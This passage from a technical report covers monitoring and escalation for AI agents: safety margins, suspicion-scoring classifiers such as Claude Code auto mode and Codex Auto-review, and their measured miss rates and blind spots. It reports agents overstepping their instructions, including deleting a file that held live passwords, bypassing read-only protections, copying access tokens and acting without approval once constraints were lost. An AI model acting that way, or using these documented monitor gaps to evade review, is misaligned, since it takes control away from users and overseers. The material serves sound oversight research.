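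Suppose a faulty version of a program spends one minute each in merging, testing and packaging, and the system then publishes it. A cancellation takes effect after 90 seconds. The analysis starts with the unsafe state, "published", and adds every state from which all available choices lead to a state already in the set. It adds the start of packaging, because publication is 60 seconds away and cancelling comes too late. It does not add the start of testing, because cancelling there still works, so the analysis ends. The overseer should measure the distance to the start of packaging rather than to publication. If a person also needs two minutes to notice the fault, noticing and cancelling together take three and a half minutes, which is longer than the whole process, so the check has to happen before merging begins.

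Sometimes an agent can't guarantee safety alone because safety also depends on what a person does. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (Tumova and Dimarogonas, 2015) treats this as a game in which a robot and a human take turns. In its example, the two assemble products and must never work on the same part at once. The robot can avoid a part the human is holding, but it can't stop the human from reaching for a part the robot is holding. The method looks for human actions to advise against so that safety becomes achievable, while restricting the human as little as possible. For instance, it would advise a pedestrian not to cross when the car is close, rather than never to cross. An agent that gives advice could use such guidelines as a middle response, although the guarantee holds only if people follow them.

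Exact reachability analysis requires a model of what every action does, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. For an agent that can write any command, the analysis is practical only on a much simpler model, such as one that tracks only the stages of a release.

### Leaving time for the overseer to respond

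Escalation has to begin early enough for the response to work. Consider a vehicle travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by a m/s². It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while a person reacts, plus an allowance for sensor error. With brakes of 5 m/s², a two-second response and a sensor error of up to 2 m, the distances are:

| | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
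|---|---|---|
| Braking | 10 m | 40 m |
| Human response | 20 m | 40 m |
| Sensor error | 2 m | 2 m |
| Escalate at | 32 m | 82 m |

At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels farther while the person reacts than while it brakes. The 32 m threshold assumes that the vehicle doesn't speed up during those two seconds and that the brakes perform as expected. If a wet road halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the threshold would be 42 m.

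The same calculation shows that a human may be the wrong overseer for this case. A gentle stop from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 25 m, so a vehicle making an ordinary stop would still be at full speed when it passed the 32 m mark, and the trigger would call for a person every time. An automatic brake that responds in 0.2 seconds would need only 14 m at full speed. A vehicle already stopping gently would have slowed enough by the 14 m mark not to trigger the brake.

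Suppose the spending agent has a cap of $1,000, no action can cost more than $40, and the agent may take up to five actions before a reviewer responds. It could spend 5 × $40 = $200 before then, so escalation must begin when $200 is left. If charges appear in the account late, the threshold has to cover those too. Two unposted purchases could total $80, which would raise the threshold to $280.

Unlike the vehicle, a purchasing agent can usually pause safely. A payment system could check the balance before each purchase and refuse any that would take spending over $1,000, so the cap would hold without a reserve. The $200 reserve lets the agent keep working while the reviewer decides. Whether that is worth the earlier interruption depends on how much harm delays and false alarms would do.

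### Slowing the agent as the margin shrinks

An overseer can also limit how much of the margin each action may use. The discrete control barrier condition, which comes from control engineering, requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now),

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. No action may use more than a fraction γ of the remaining margin. If the agent starts with a margin of h₀, then after k actions it still has at least (1 − γ)ᵏ·h₀, which is never negative.

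With γ = 0.2, the spending agent may use up to a fifth of its remaining money on each action. This doesn't restrict the agent until it has less than $200, because a fifth of $200 is $40, the most it can spend on any action. Below $200 the limit tightens, to $32 with $160 left and $25.60 with $128 left. Starting from $200, an agent that always spent as much as allowed would have about $66 left after five actions. Without the condition, it would have nothing. Setting γ = 1 only requires the next state to be safe, while γ = 0.1 would start to restrict the agent below $400.

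The condition can trigger review of any purchase that would break it, or it can narrow the agent's scope without stopping the agent. But it also makes the last of the budget hard to use. For example, an agent with $100 left would need approval for a legitimate $35 purchase.

The guarantee holds only if the agent always has some action that satisfies the condition. The spending agent always does, because it can buy nothing. For the vehicle, the distance to the obstacle is a bad choice of h, because when the vehicle is 5 m away and moving at 10 m/s, no action keeps h positive. Defining h as the distance minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2a), solves this. Under full braking, both terms shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds.

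### Margins for software agents

The distance to a constraint is easiest to measure when the constraint is a budget, such as a limit on money, computing time or messages sent. An overseer can also count affected systems. In the branch deletion example, suppose the agent may delete at most 20 shared branches without approval. Its pattern matches 60, so a single command takes the margin from 20 to −40. A trigger based only on the current count would not fire until the branches were gone. The monitor therefore has to work out the effect of a proposed command before it runs, for instance by listing the branches that the pattern matches.

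Another useful distance is the number of steps until an action becomes irreversible. An order may be cancellable until the warehouse ships it, and a mail system can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it. If a reviewer usually takes half an hour to respond, the ten-minute hold gives little protection.

When no simple formula predicts what the agent will do next, developers can estimate the probability of a violation from past behaviour. There is still little work on this for language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers specify, verify and enforce safety rules, included only one study of probabilistic safety. That study, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), presents a monitor that combines recorded runs with probabilistic model checking, a method for calculating how likely a system is to satisfy a stated property.

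One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each combination leads to another in previously recorded runs. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%. The method can add one to the count of every physically possible transition to avoid treating rare events as impossible.

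The probability of staying safe from any state is then the average of that probability over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, an agent outside the kitchen with the stove on has a 60% chance of going back at each step, a 30% chance of staying out and a 10% chance of breaking the rule. If going back counts as a safe ending, its probability P of staying safe satisfies P = 0.6 + 0.3P, which gives P ≈ 0.86. Because this is below a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would add a warning to the agent's prompt, stating the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent can then decide to turn off the stove before leaving.

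In tests with household agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents completed 80.4% as many tasks as they did without a monitor. Halting the agent under the strictest settings reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than they did with warnings.

Wang and colleagues also tested the learned monitor on seven scenarios in a driving simulator, where the vehicle's software was not a language model. They compared it with REDriver, a monitor that uses a safety margin. The two seconds a human takes to respond in the vehicle example is a rough standard for judging the warnings. With a threshold of 0.3 on the probability of staying safe, the learned monitor gave more than two seconds' warning in four scenarios, and with a threshold of 0.7 it did so in six. REDriver did so in four scenarios at its strictest setting and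 in one at each of its two looser settings. The difference was largest before one collision, when the learned monitor gave 38.66 seconds' warning and REDriver gave 1.71, both at their strictest settings.

However, a monitor that fired at the start of every drive would also give long warnings, so warning length alone doesn't show that a monitor is good. The paper reports warnings of up to 15.84 seconds at a threshold with no false alarms, apparently 0.3, and the longest warnings came only at stricter thresholds. With enough recorded runs, the method can guarantee that its estimates are close to the true probabilities, but the driving tests used just 30 per scenario, which is far too few. The comparison suggests that predicting behaviour can give earlier warning than measuring the present margin, but it doesn't show how many extra false alarms come with the earlier warning.

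### The proximity trigger in an IETF draft

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a common protocol that includes margin triggers and describes how a controller outside the agent should hand decisions to a person. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard, and its September 2026 version may be cited only as "work in progress".

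Under the draft's proximity trigger, the operator declares a condition and a response in advance. The condition can be a record entering a particular state, a number such as a balance crossing a threshold, or a pattern of events appearing in the log. The response can be "BLOCK", which freezes all changes until a person decides, or "NOTIFY", which alerts the person and lets the agent continue. The controller must check the condition after every new log entry, even if the agent hasn't asked to do anything. This catches changes made by other people or systems, but the check comes after an action has taken effect, so the threshold must be at least one maximum-sized action away from the actual limit.

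A separate rule covers budgets. By default, the controller warns a person once the agent has used 80% of its budget, and the agent continues to the next natural stopping point. The person can let it continue to a chosen point, add money, stop it or postpone the remaining work, but can't simply approve. If the money runs out first, everything stops immediately.

For the $1,000 cap, 80% happens to match the $200 threshold. A fixed percentage won't match in general, because the reserve needed depends on how large the actions are and how quickly the reviewer responds. With a $100 cap, the warning would come with $20 left, less than the price of one purchase. With a $10,000 cap, it would come with $2,000 left, at least 50 purchases early. An operator should calculate the reserve and then convert it to a percentage.

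The draft also keeps the margin separate from the agent's own confidence. If one of the controller's triggers fires when the agent has declared no uncertainty, the controller records the discrepancy for later review. An overseer could use those records to see where the agent tends to approach limits without declaring uncertainty.

### What a margin requires

A margin can only be computed for a written constraint, and many things people care about aren't written down. The researcher with the secretary agent didn't discover that students should come first until the agent had turned them away, so no one could have computed a distance to that rule beforehand.

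The monitor also has to be able to measure the state. If three agents share the $1,000 cap and each can take five actions before the reviewer responds, together they could spend $600 before then. A monitor that tracks only one agent's purchases would escalate too late.

The hardest requirement to meet is a meaningful distance. A permission is usually either present or absent, and an agent that lacks approval to publish is no closer to having it after doing most of the work. One email can disclose a confidential file in full, so there is no gradual approach to detect. An invented measure, such as how closely a message resembles forbidden ones, can be unreliable because changing a single word might make a harmless message harmful. If someone can state the most that one action could change the distance, the overseer can set a reserve, as in the two worked examples. If a single action can cross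 the whole distance, the overseer needs to check each action before it runs.

Even a good margin measures only closeness to the stated limit. It will trigger a false alarm when an agent spends its last $200 exactly as planned, and it will miss the mistake when an agent buys the wrong $30 part with $900 left. A margin can't replace the other signals, and some dangerous patterns appear only over a whole sequence of actions.

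### Computing the margin outside the agent

On long tasks, an agent may lose track of how close it is to a safety constraint. The software that runs it often replaces older parts of its history with a summary, which can preserve the goal but leave out the limits. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how agents behave when this happens. They ran five models through simulated office and technical tasks that contained no malicious instructions and could be finished without breaking any rule. In the main comparison, which covered ten kinds of task, the agents were under pressure to finish, and a forbidden action became available partway through.

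Agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs when the summary left out the constraints, and in none of 250 runs when the researchers restored the constraints and changed nothing else. One task was to prepare to roll production software back to an earlier version and wait for the release owner's approval. The summary kept the goal and the target version but omitted the need for approval, and the agent went ahead without approval in all 25 runs. Summarising did not cause violations by itself, since in 100 runs on four of the tasks, a summary that kept the constraints led to none, while one that omitted them led to violations in 87% of runs.

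The researchers removed the constraints on purpose, so the 62% doesn't show how often real agents lose them. It is also unsurprising that agents break rules they can no longer access. The result matters for triggers because an agent that has lost a constraint has no basis for detecting that it is close to violating it. Its uncertainty could be low, and any margin it calculated would leave out the missing constraint.

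A program outside the agent doesn't have this problem. The study's scoring program had the full list of authorised actions, read the state of the simulated environment directly and identified violations afterwards. A monitor with the same information could have checked each action before it ran. Ying and colleagues didn't test such a monitor, so this is an inference from their design. Many of their limits were permissions, so the monitor would give a yes or no for them instead of a distance.

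They recommend preserving constraints whenever the software shortens an agent's history. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it may not be enough. In an earlier experiment on six other kinds of task, agents that could still see the constraints took an unauthorised action in 9.33% of the 300 runs where they had the chance.

Moving the calculation outside the agent helps only if the agent can't change it. Sato's draft requires the same access controls for threshold settings as for the configuration of the agent's authority. An outside monitor can still miss violations. Qin and colleagues tested their external control layer for physical agents in 1,000 simulated trials, where it stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed after an action had begun, it reduced the rate at which agents continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. It detected 61.3% of the violations that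 arose during execution, compared with none for systems that checked actions only before they started.

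## Scoring how suspicious a proposed action looks

A program outside the agent can check written limits, but many harmful actions break none. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to clean up a folder of five files. A cautious agent would delete only the obvious rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four coding agents in the example deleted .env.old, which held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The deletion wasn't close to breaking a set limit, and an agent could be quite certain that an old file was rubbish. To catch such a case, a monitor has to compare the action with what the user wanted and express the result as a suspicion score.

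### Three kinds of monitor

One kind of monitor is a second language model that reads all or part of the session record and rates how suspicious the proposed action looks. It can consider the request, the command and a policy written in ordinary language, and it can give a reason for its rating. But it can use only the text, and every rating requires another model run. The meaning of the rating also depends on the prompt, which determines whether the model returns a yes or no, a probability or a score out of ten.

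A detector of unusual behaviour compares the action with a record of past ones. It might score each command by its surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the share of past commands of the same type. If one command in 1,000 deleted something from the shared server, the next such deletion scores about 10. The detector needs no definition of harm, so it can pick up problems that nobody listed in advance. But rare actions are often harmless, like the first use of a newly installed tool. In the running example of 10,000 actions a week, an overseer who flags the rarest 1% gets 100 alerts whether or not any of them is bad. And if the record comes from an agent that regularly does something bad, that action will get a low score.

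Developers can also train a probe on a model's activations to recognise a type of situation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this for conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Their preferred probe gives each token a score for how strongly it suggests high stakes and a weight for how much that score should count. It then converts the weighted average of the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor.

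The probes sorted conversations well, with an average AUROC above 0.91 on data very different from their training examples. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model found 55%. In the running example, 43% would mean catching about 22 of the 50 actions that matter and raising about 100 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter, followed by a monitor that uses more compute.

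Their version of that arrangement wouldn't transfer directly to an agent's traffic. Because the probe's scores were imperfectly calibrated, they sent the language model the cases closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5, and then averaged the two monitors' scores. Choosing cases near the median makes sense on their test sets, where half the cases were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two groups. If only 0.5% of an agent's actions need a closer look, the median action is ordinary and the doubtful cases will be near the top of the ranking.

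The tests also measure how well a probe separates clear cases, rather than how it handles borderline ones. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded everything it rated from 4 to 7, along with cases in which it had low confidence. A high score means that the situation is serious, not that the action is wrong, so an assistant that answers medical questions would repeatedly set off this probe while giving good advice. The probe can also react to single words. One harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit scored as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

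### Severity is not probability

Many suspicion scores measure how bad an action is, but an overseer can easily mistake them for the probability that it is bad. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) shows the difference by measuring the same behaviour both ways.

They wanted a public substitute for the monitoring that AI companies do privately. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor large amounts of internal traffic from their agents and have described some of what they found in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In one of OpenAI's cases, GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Monitoring real traffic can turn up behaviour that test designers didn't anticipate, but independent researchers can't study the records.

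Lim and Neo instead took 100 public recordings of real coding sessions and cut each one partway through. A language model then simulated the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, steering the agent towards a temptation. In one scenario, the file the agent had to edit was read-only. In another, the agent's login failed while a colleague's login was in a nearby file. In the third, the user only asked questions and never requested a change. Lim and Neo ran three agents on every combination of recording and scenario, for 900 runs in all.

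A judge model then rated how far each agent had gone beyond its instructions and how serious the consequences were, both from 1 to 10. Separate judges decided whether the specific behaviour had occurred, and could mark a yes as a "tough call" if the action was close to the limit of what the user had authorised. With the read-only file, the agents bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, but their average severity score was only about 1.8 out of 10.

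The researchers then repeated the scenario with an explicit project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the agents stopped bypassing the protection entirely. The third, Kimi K3, still bypassed it in 13 of 100 runs, far fewer than before. Its average severity score nevertheless rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, perhaps because the judge scored breaking a stated rule as more severe.

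An overseer can estimate a probability from a score by checking past cases. If reviewers examine 60 actions with a severity of 4 and decide that three needed escalation, a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 5% on that traffic. That figure depends on what the reviewers consider worth escalating. One person checked 30 of these runs without knowing the yes-or-no judges' verdicts. The person and the judges agreed on every case they could decide in the read-only and login scenarios, and on seven of ten in the questions-only scenario. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The written criteria counted any edit, but the person ignored edits that didn't affect how the program ran. By the person's standard, nearly half of the judge's positive verdicts in that scenario would have been false alarms.

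### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a language-model monitor, and most actions never reach it. Text searches, code navigation, and file reads and edits inside the project folder skip it, and users can add narrow rules to exempt other actions, such as running code formatters. Everything else goes to the classifier, including running shell commands, making web requests, using external tools, changing files outside the project and launching more agents.

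When a user turns on auto mode, the system suspends any of their rules that allow arbitrary code to run, such as permission to run every shell command or every Python script. Anthropic explains that these rules would otherwise let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier.

The classifier runs on Sonnet 4.6 and follows fixed instructions with more than twenty rules for blocking actions. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A short list of exceptions allows routine actions that match a rule, such as installing a package that the project already lists. The instructions also tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission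 to act.

The branch deletion is a shell command, so it goes first to the fast filter, which errs towards blocking. If the filter flags it, the reasoning stage receives the same text with only the final instruction changed. This lets the system reuse almost all of the computation from the first pass, and most of the extra computation is the reasoning itself. The instructions state that a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise a mass deletion, so the classifier should block the command and return the reason to the agent.

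Anthropic tested the filter alone and the full pipeline on three sets of actions:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage runs only on actions that the filter has flagged and can only release them, so it can never increase false positives or reduce misses. By these figures, it released about 95% of the filter's false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. In the running example, that would remove about 806 false alarms a week but let through an average of 5.2 more of the 50 actions that matter. The second stage is therefore worth adding only if missing one of those actions does less harm than about 155 false alarms.

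The set of 52 real cases is small, and it leaves out any action that nobody noticed. The cases come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The 6.6% figure is presumably an average over repeated runs, since 6.6% of 52 is about 3.4 actions.

### Why the classifier sees only part of the record

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes all other text the agent wrote, because a plausible justification such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could mislead the classifier. It also removes tool results, since web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent receives them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to redirect the agent.

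Anthropic compared this arrangement with others. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so the classifier needs the user's messages, which contain the permission.

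Because of this omission, if an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it by looking up the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the omission helps the classifier resist hostile content.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes awaiting review), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the shared history of those changes. The classifier recognises the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval to the new one.

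More rules about danger wouldn't prevent these misses, because the classifier already judged the danger correctly. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Another option is to score danger and consent separately. A dangerous action could then proceed if the user had clearly consented, be blocked if there was no consent, or lead to a question if the user had only made a loosely related remark. The force-push is a borderline state of that last kind, but auto mode's classifier can only allow or block it.

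*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates consent by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence that someone authorised it. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. Each of the 50 scenarios places one action in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. A monitor that always approves, always refuses, or judges only how dangerous the action looks therefore gets exactly half right.

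Three security specialists labelled all 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186. The students in Pochampally's study agreed on only about half of their scenarios. The specialists probably agreed more often because each of their contexts came with a written policy and an explicit record of who had granted what.

Two of the eight monitors made no mistakes on the 160 contexts reserved for testing: the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed every lawful action and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is expected because a description of a refund is equally harmless whether or not anyone has authorised the refund.

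These results make a general inability to understand permission a less likely explanation for auto mode's consent errors. The best monitors can apply a clear grant of permission, but a user's passing remark is weaker evidence of consent, and no policy defines how far it extends. An overseer could make permissions clearer by having users record in advance what they authorise.

### Blocks that are not judgments

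A monitor can also appear strict because it is broken. Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to list the policy's requirements and the relevant evidence along with its decision. In each of three runs, it failed to produce a readable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 contexts. The system executes an action only after a clear approval, so every failure looked like a refusal.

In an earlier run with the same instructions, none of the 80 forbidden actions went ahead, but the monitor had refused only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because its output was unreadable. Only 10 of the 80 lawful actions went through. Forcing the output into a fixed format made all the decisions readable, and 71 lawful actions then went through, while still no forbidden ones did. An overseer should therefore count unreadable verdicts separately from refusals, because fixing them requires repairing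 the software, and lowering the threshold would not help.

Adding a second monitor can help a lot or do mostly harm. The researchers combined monitors on 1,215 requests from public examples of access policies, allowing a request only if every monitor approved it. Qwen3.5-9B alone wrongly approved 261 forbidden requests. Adding Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 of those errors but blocked eight more lawful requests. Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved only one forbidden request, and adding Safeguard removed that error but blocked 171 more lawful requests. If escalation means sending an action to another model, that model's value depends on whether it corrects the original monitor's errors.

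### How Codex Auto-review decides

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a different rule to select actions for review. It normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It must request approval before doing anything outside those limits, such as contacting a website. Auto-review sends these requests to a separate agent instead of the user.

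Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

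With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. It considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Like auto mode, it gives a reason with each refusal and stops the agent after repeated refusals.

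The snapshot is the same size as the running example, in which a careful reviewer would want to check 50 actions, but it contains only seven denials. OpenAI's traffic may contain fewer such actions, the sandbox may have made some of them harmless, or Auto-review may have approved some it should have stopped. Counts of approvals and denials can't distinguish these explanations, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested Auto-review on cases with known answers.

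Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic actions that followed hostile instructions to run remote code, reveal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Some misses may therefore reflect disagreement about the threshold, as in the dispute over edits to comments.

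Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In their own tests, it approved some commands that it should have left to the user, and they don't expect monitors of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so an agent can delete the wrong files in its permitted folder without asking for approval.

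### Comparing the two designs

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, actions under the user's narrow rules | Anything inside the sandbox, actions under the user's rules |
| Shell commands | Reviewed unless a narrow rule allows them | Reviewed only if they need to leave the sandbox |
| Test of misses | 52 real overeager actions: missed 17% | Synthetic overeager actions: missed 9.7% |
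| Test of false alarms | 10,000 real tool calls: blocked 0.4% | Real requests that users had approved: denied 0.9% |

The table does not establish that Auto-review misses fewer dangerous actions, because one company used real incidents and the other used synthetic ones, which may be easier to recognise. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of its synthetic cases, but those were all attempts to send data out, so they also differed in kind.

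The false alarm rates aren't comparable either. Auto-review's 0.9% covers only actions that tried to leave the sandbox. As a share of all actions in the snapshot, its false alarms come to 0.07%. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier, so it is unclear which figure to compare with its 0.4%. Some of the Auto-review denials counted as false alarms may also have been correct, since a user's approval doesn't prove that an action was safe.

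A sandbox enforces its limits whether or not a model judges the action correctly, but it does not protect what is inside it. Auto mode can stop a destructive local command that a sandbox would permit, but only if the classifier recognises it. How well either works also depends on the exceptions users create. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, the kind of rule that auto mode suspends.

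### Effects that the command does not reveal

Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to judge a command's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. This works when the script is part of the agent's own tool calls, but not when the harmful code was already in the project and the classifier sees only the command that runs it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. The same command could remove a folder of build products that anyone can regenerate in one project, and the source code and its whole history in another. Reading the command alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

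An alternative system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, cuts off the network, runs the command, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves; otherwise, Caper restores the copy and gives the agent a reason.

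The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same approving model performed very differently depending on what it received:

| What the approver receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
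| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of the effects, the approver could prevent harm only by treating nearly every action as suspicious. Predicting the effects made the approver safer but no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Observing the effects made a borderline case clear, because the approver no longer had to predict what the tool would do.

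Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with another company's model as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and in 6.9% when they replaced the classifier with Caper and kept everything else the same. They designed these tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, so a large gap is unsurprising. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, which covers a wider range of harms, the rates were 14.8% with the classifier and 10.0% with Caper. They didn't run Auto-review, because most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace and would never reach it. A different group has tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests.

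A system can run a command in advance only if it can undo the effects. Restoring a folder undoes file changes, but it can't take back an email or a payment. For those, Caper blocks the connection and reports its destination, the process that attempted it and the files that process had read, but it can't observe what the email or payment would have done.

### Choosing between continue, ask and stop

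Auto mode and Auto-review either allow or refuse an action. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to choose between three responses, which are continue, ask and stop. Its main idea is that the right response depends on how close the harm is. Each harmful run in the training data is marked with the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which an intervention can still prevent the harm.

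Suppose an agent adds an outside address to an email containing customer records, then puts the message in a queue that holds it for ten minutes. The risk becomes visible when the agent adds the address. Queueing the message breaks the policy, and the last chance to intervene is just before the mail leaves. During training, the monitor's answer earns a score that depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
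|---|---|---|---|
| No risk visible yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, policy not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that breaks the policy, with time left to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After that step, with time left | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking a question is best while the facts are unsettled, but at the last moment it is as bad as doing nothing. The table quantifies the objection that asking can use up the time in which an override would have worked.

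The training samples several answers at the same point in a run and subtracts the average score of the others from each answer's score. Suppose four answers at the second stage are one "ask" (scoring 1), one "stop" (0.5) and two "continue" (−1 each). Asking gets 1 − (0.5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1.5, stopping gets about 0.83, and each "continue" gets about −1.17. The training makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely. Because the training compares only answers from the same point, a mistake later in the run doesn't count against an answer that was right at the time.

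A monitor trained only on violations would intervene too often, so Gu and colleagues also used its false alarms. When a type of false alarm recurs, the monitor writes a rule explaining why the flagged behavior was harmless. The system keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar cases that were real violations. On 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same task, this raised the share of pairs in which the monitor judged both runs correctly from 68.2% to 75.5%.

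The researchers then tested two sizes of the monitor on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks, along with several general models that received the same instructions:

| | Unsafe runs with no intervention in time | Safe runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

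The larger version missed about as many unsafe runs as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupted more than twice as many safe ones. Its advantage is that an overseer can run it on modest hardware. These rates are per run, and false alarms accumulate over a run, so they aren't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4% per action.

The training covers asking in more detail than the results do. The main comparison combines "ask" and "stop" into a single category of intervention, so it doesn't show how often the monitor asked when a question would have been enough. It also counts an "ask" as an intervention only when the monitor rates the risk at 50 or more. An "ask" with a lower rating counts as letting the action continue, even though the person would still have to answer the question. The monitor could therefore interrupt more safe runs in practice than the 20% to 25% shown in the table.

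## Choosing thresholds from costs and error rates

To justify a threshold for StepSafe's risk rating, an overseer needs to know how often actions with a given score turn out bad, and how the harm from a bad action compares with the burden of a check. The rating itself provides no basis for choosing 50.

### From a score to a probability

The overseer starts with a calibration set, a collection of past actions that each have a score and a verdict from a careful reviewer. In the running example, suppose the reviewer labels a full week of 10,000 actions, which a monitor has scored from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the 50 actions needing a closer look are also the ones that would do harm. A reliability table then compares the scores with what happened (the counts are invented):

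| Suspicion score | Actions | Harmful | Observed frequency | Fitted curve at mid-band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 350 | 7 | 2% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 110 | 11 | 10% | 12.8% |
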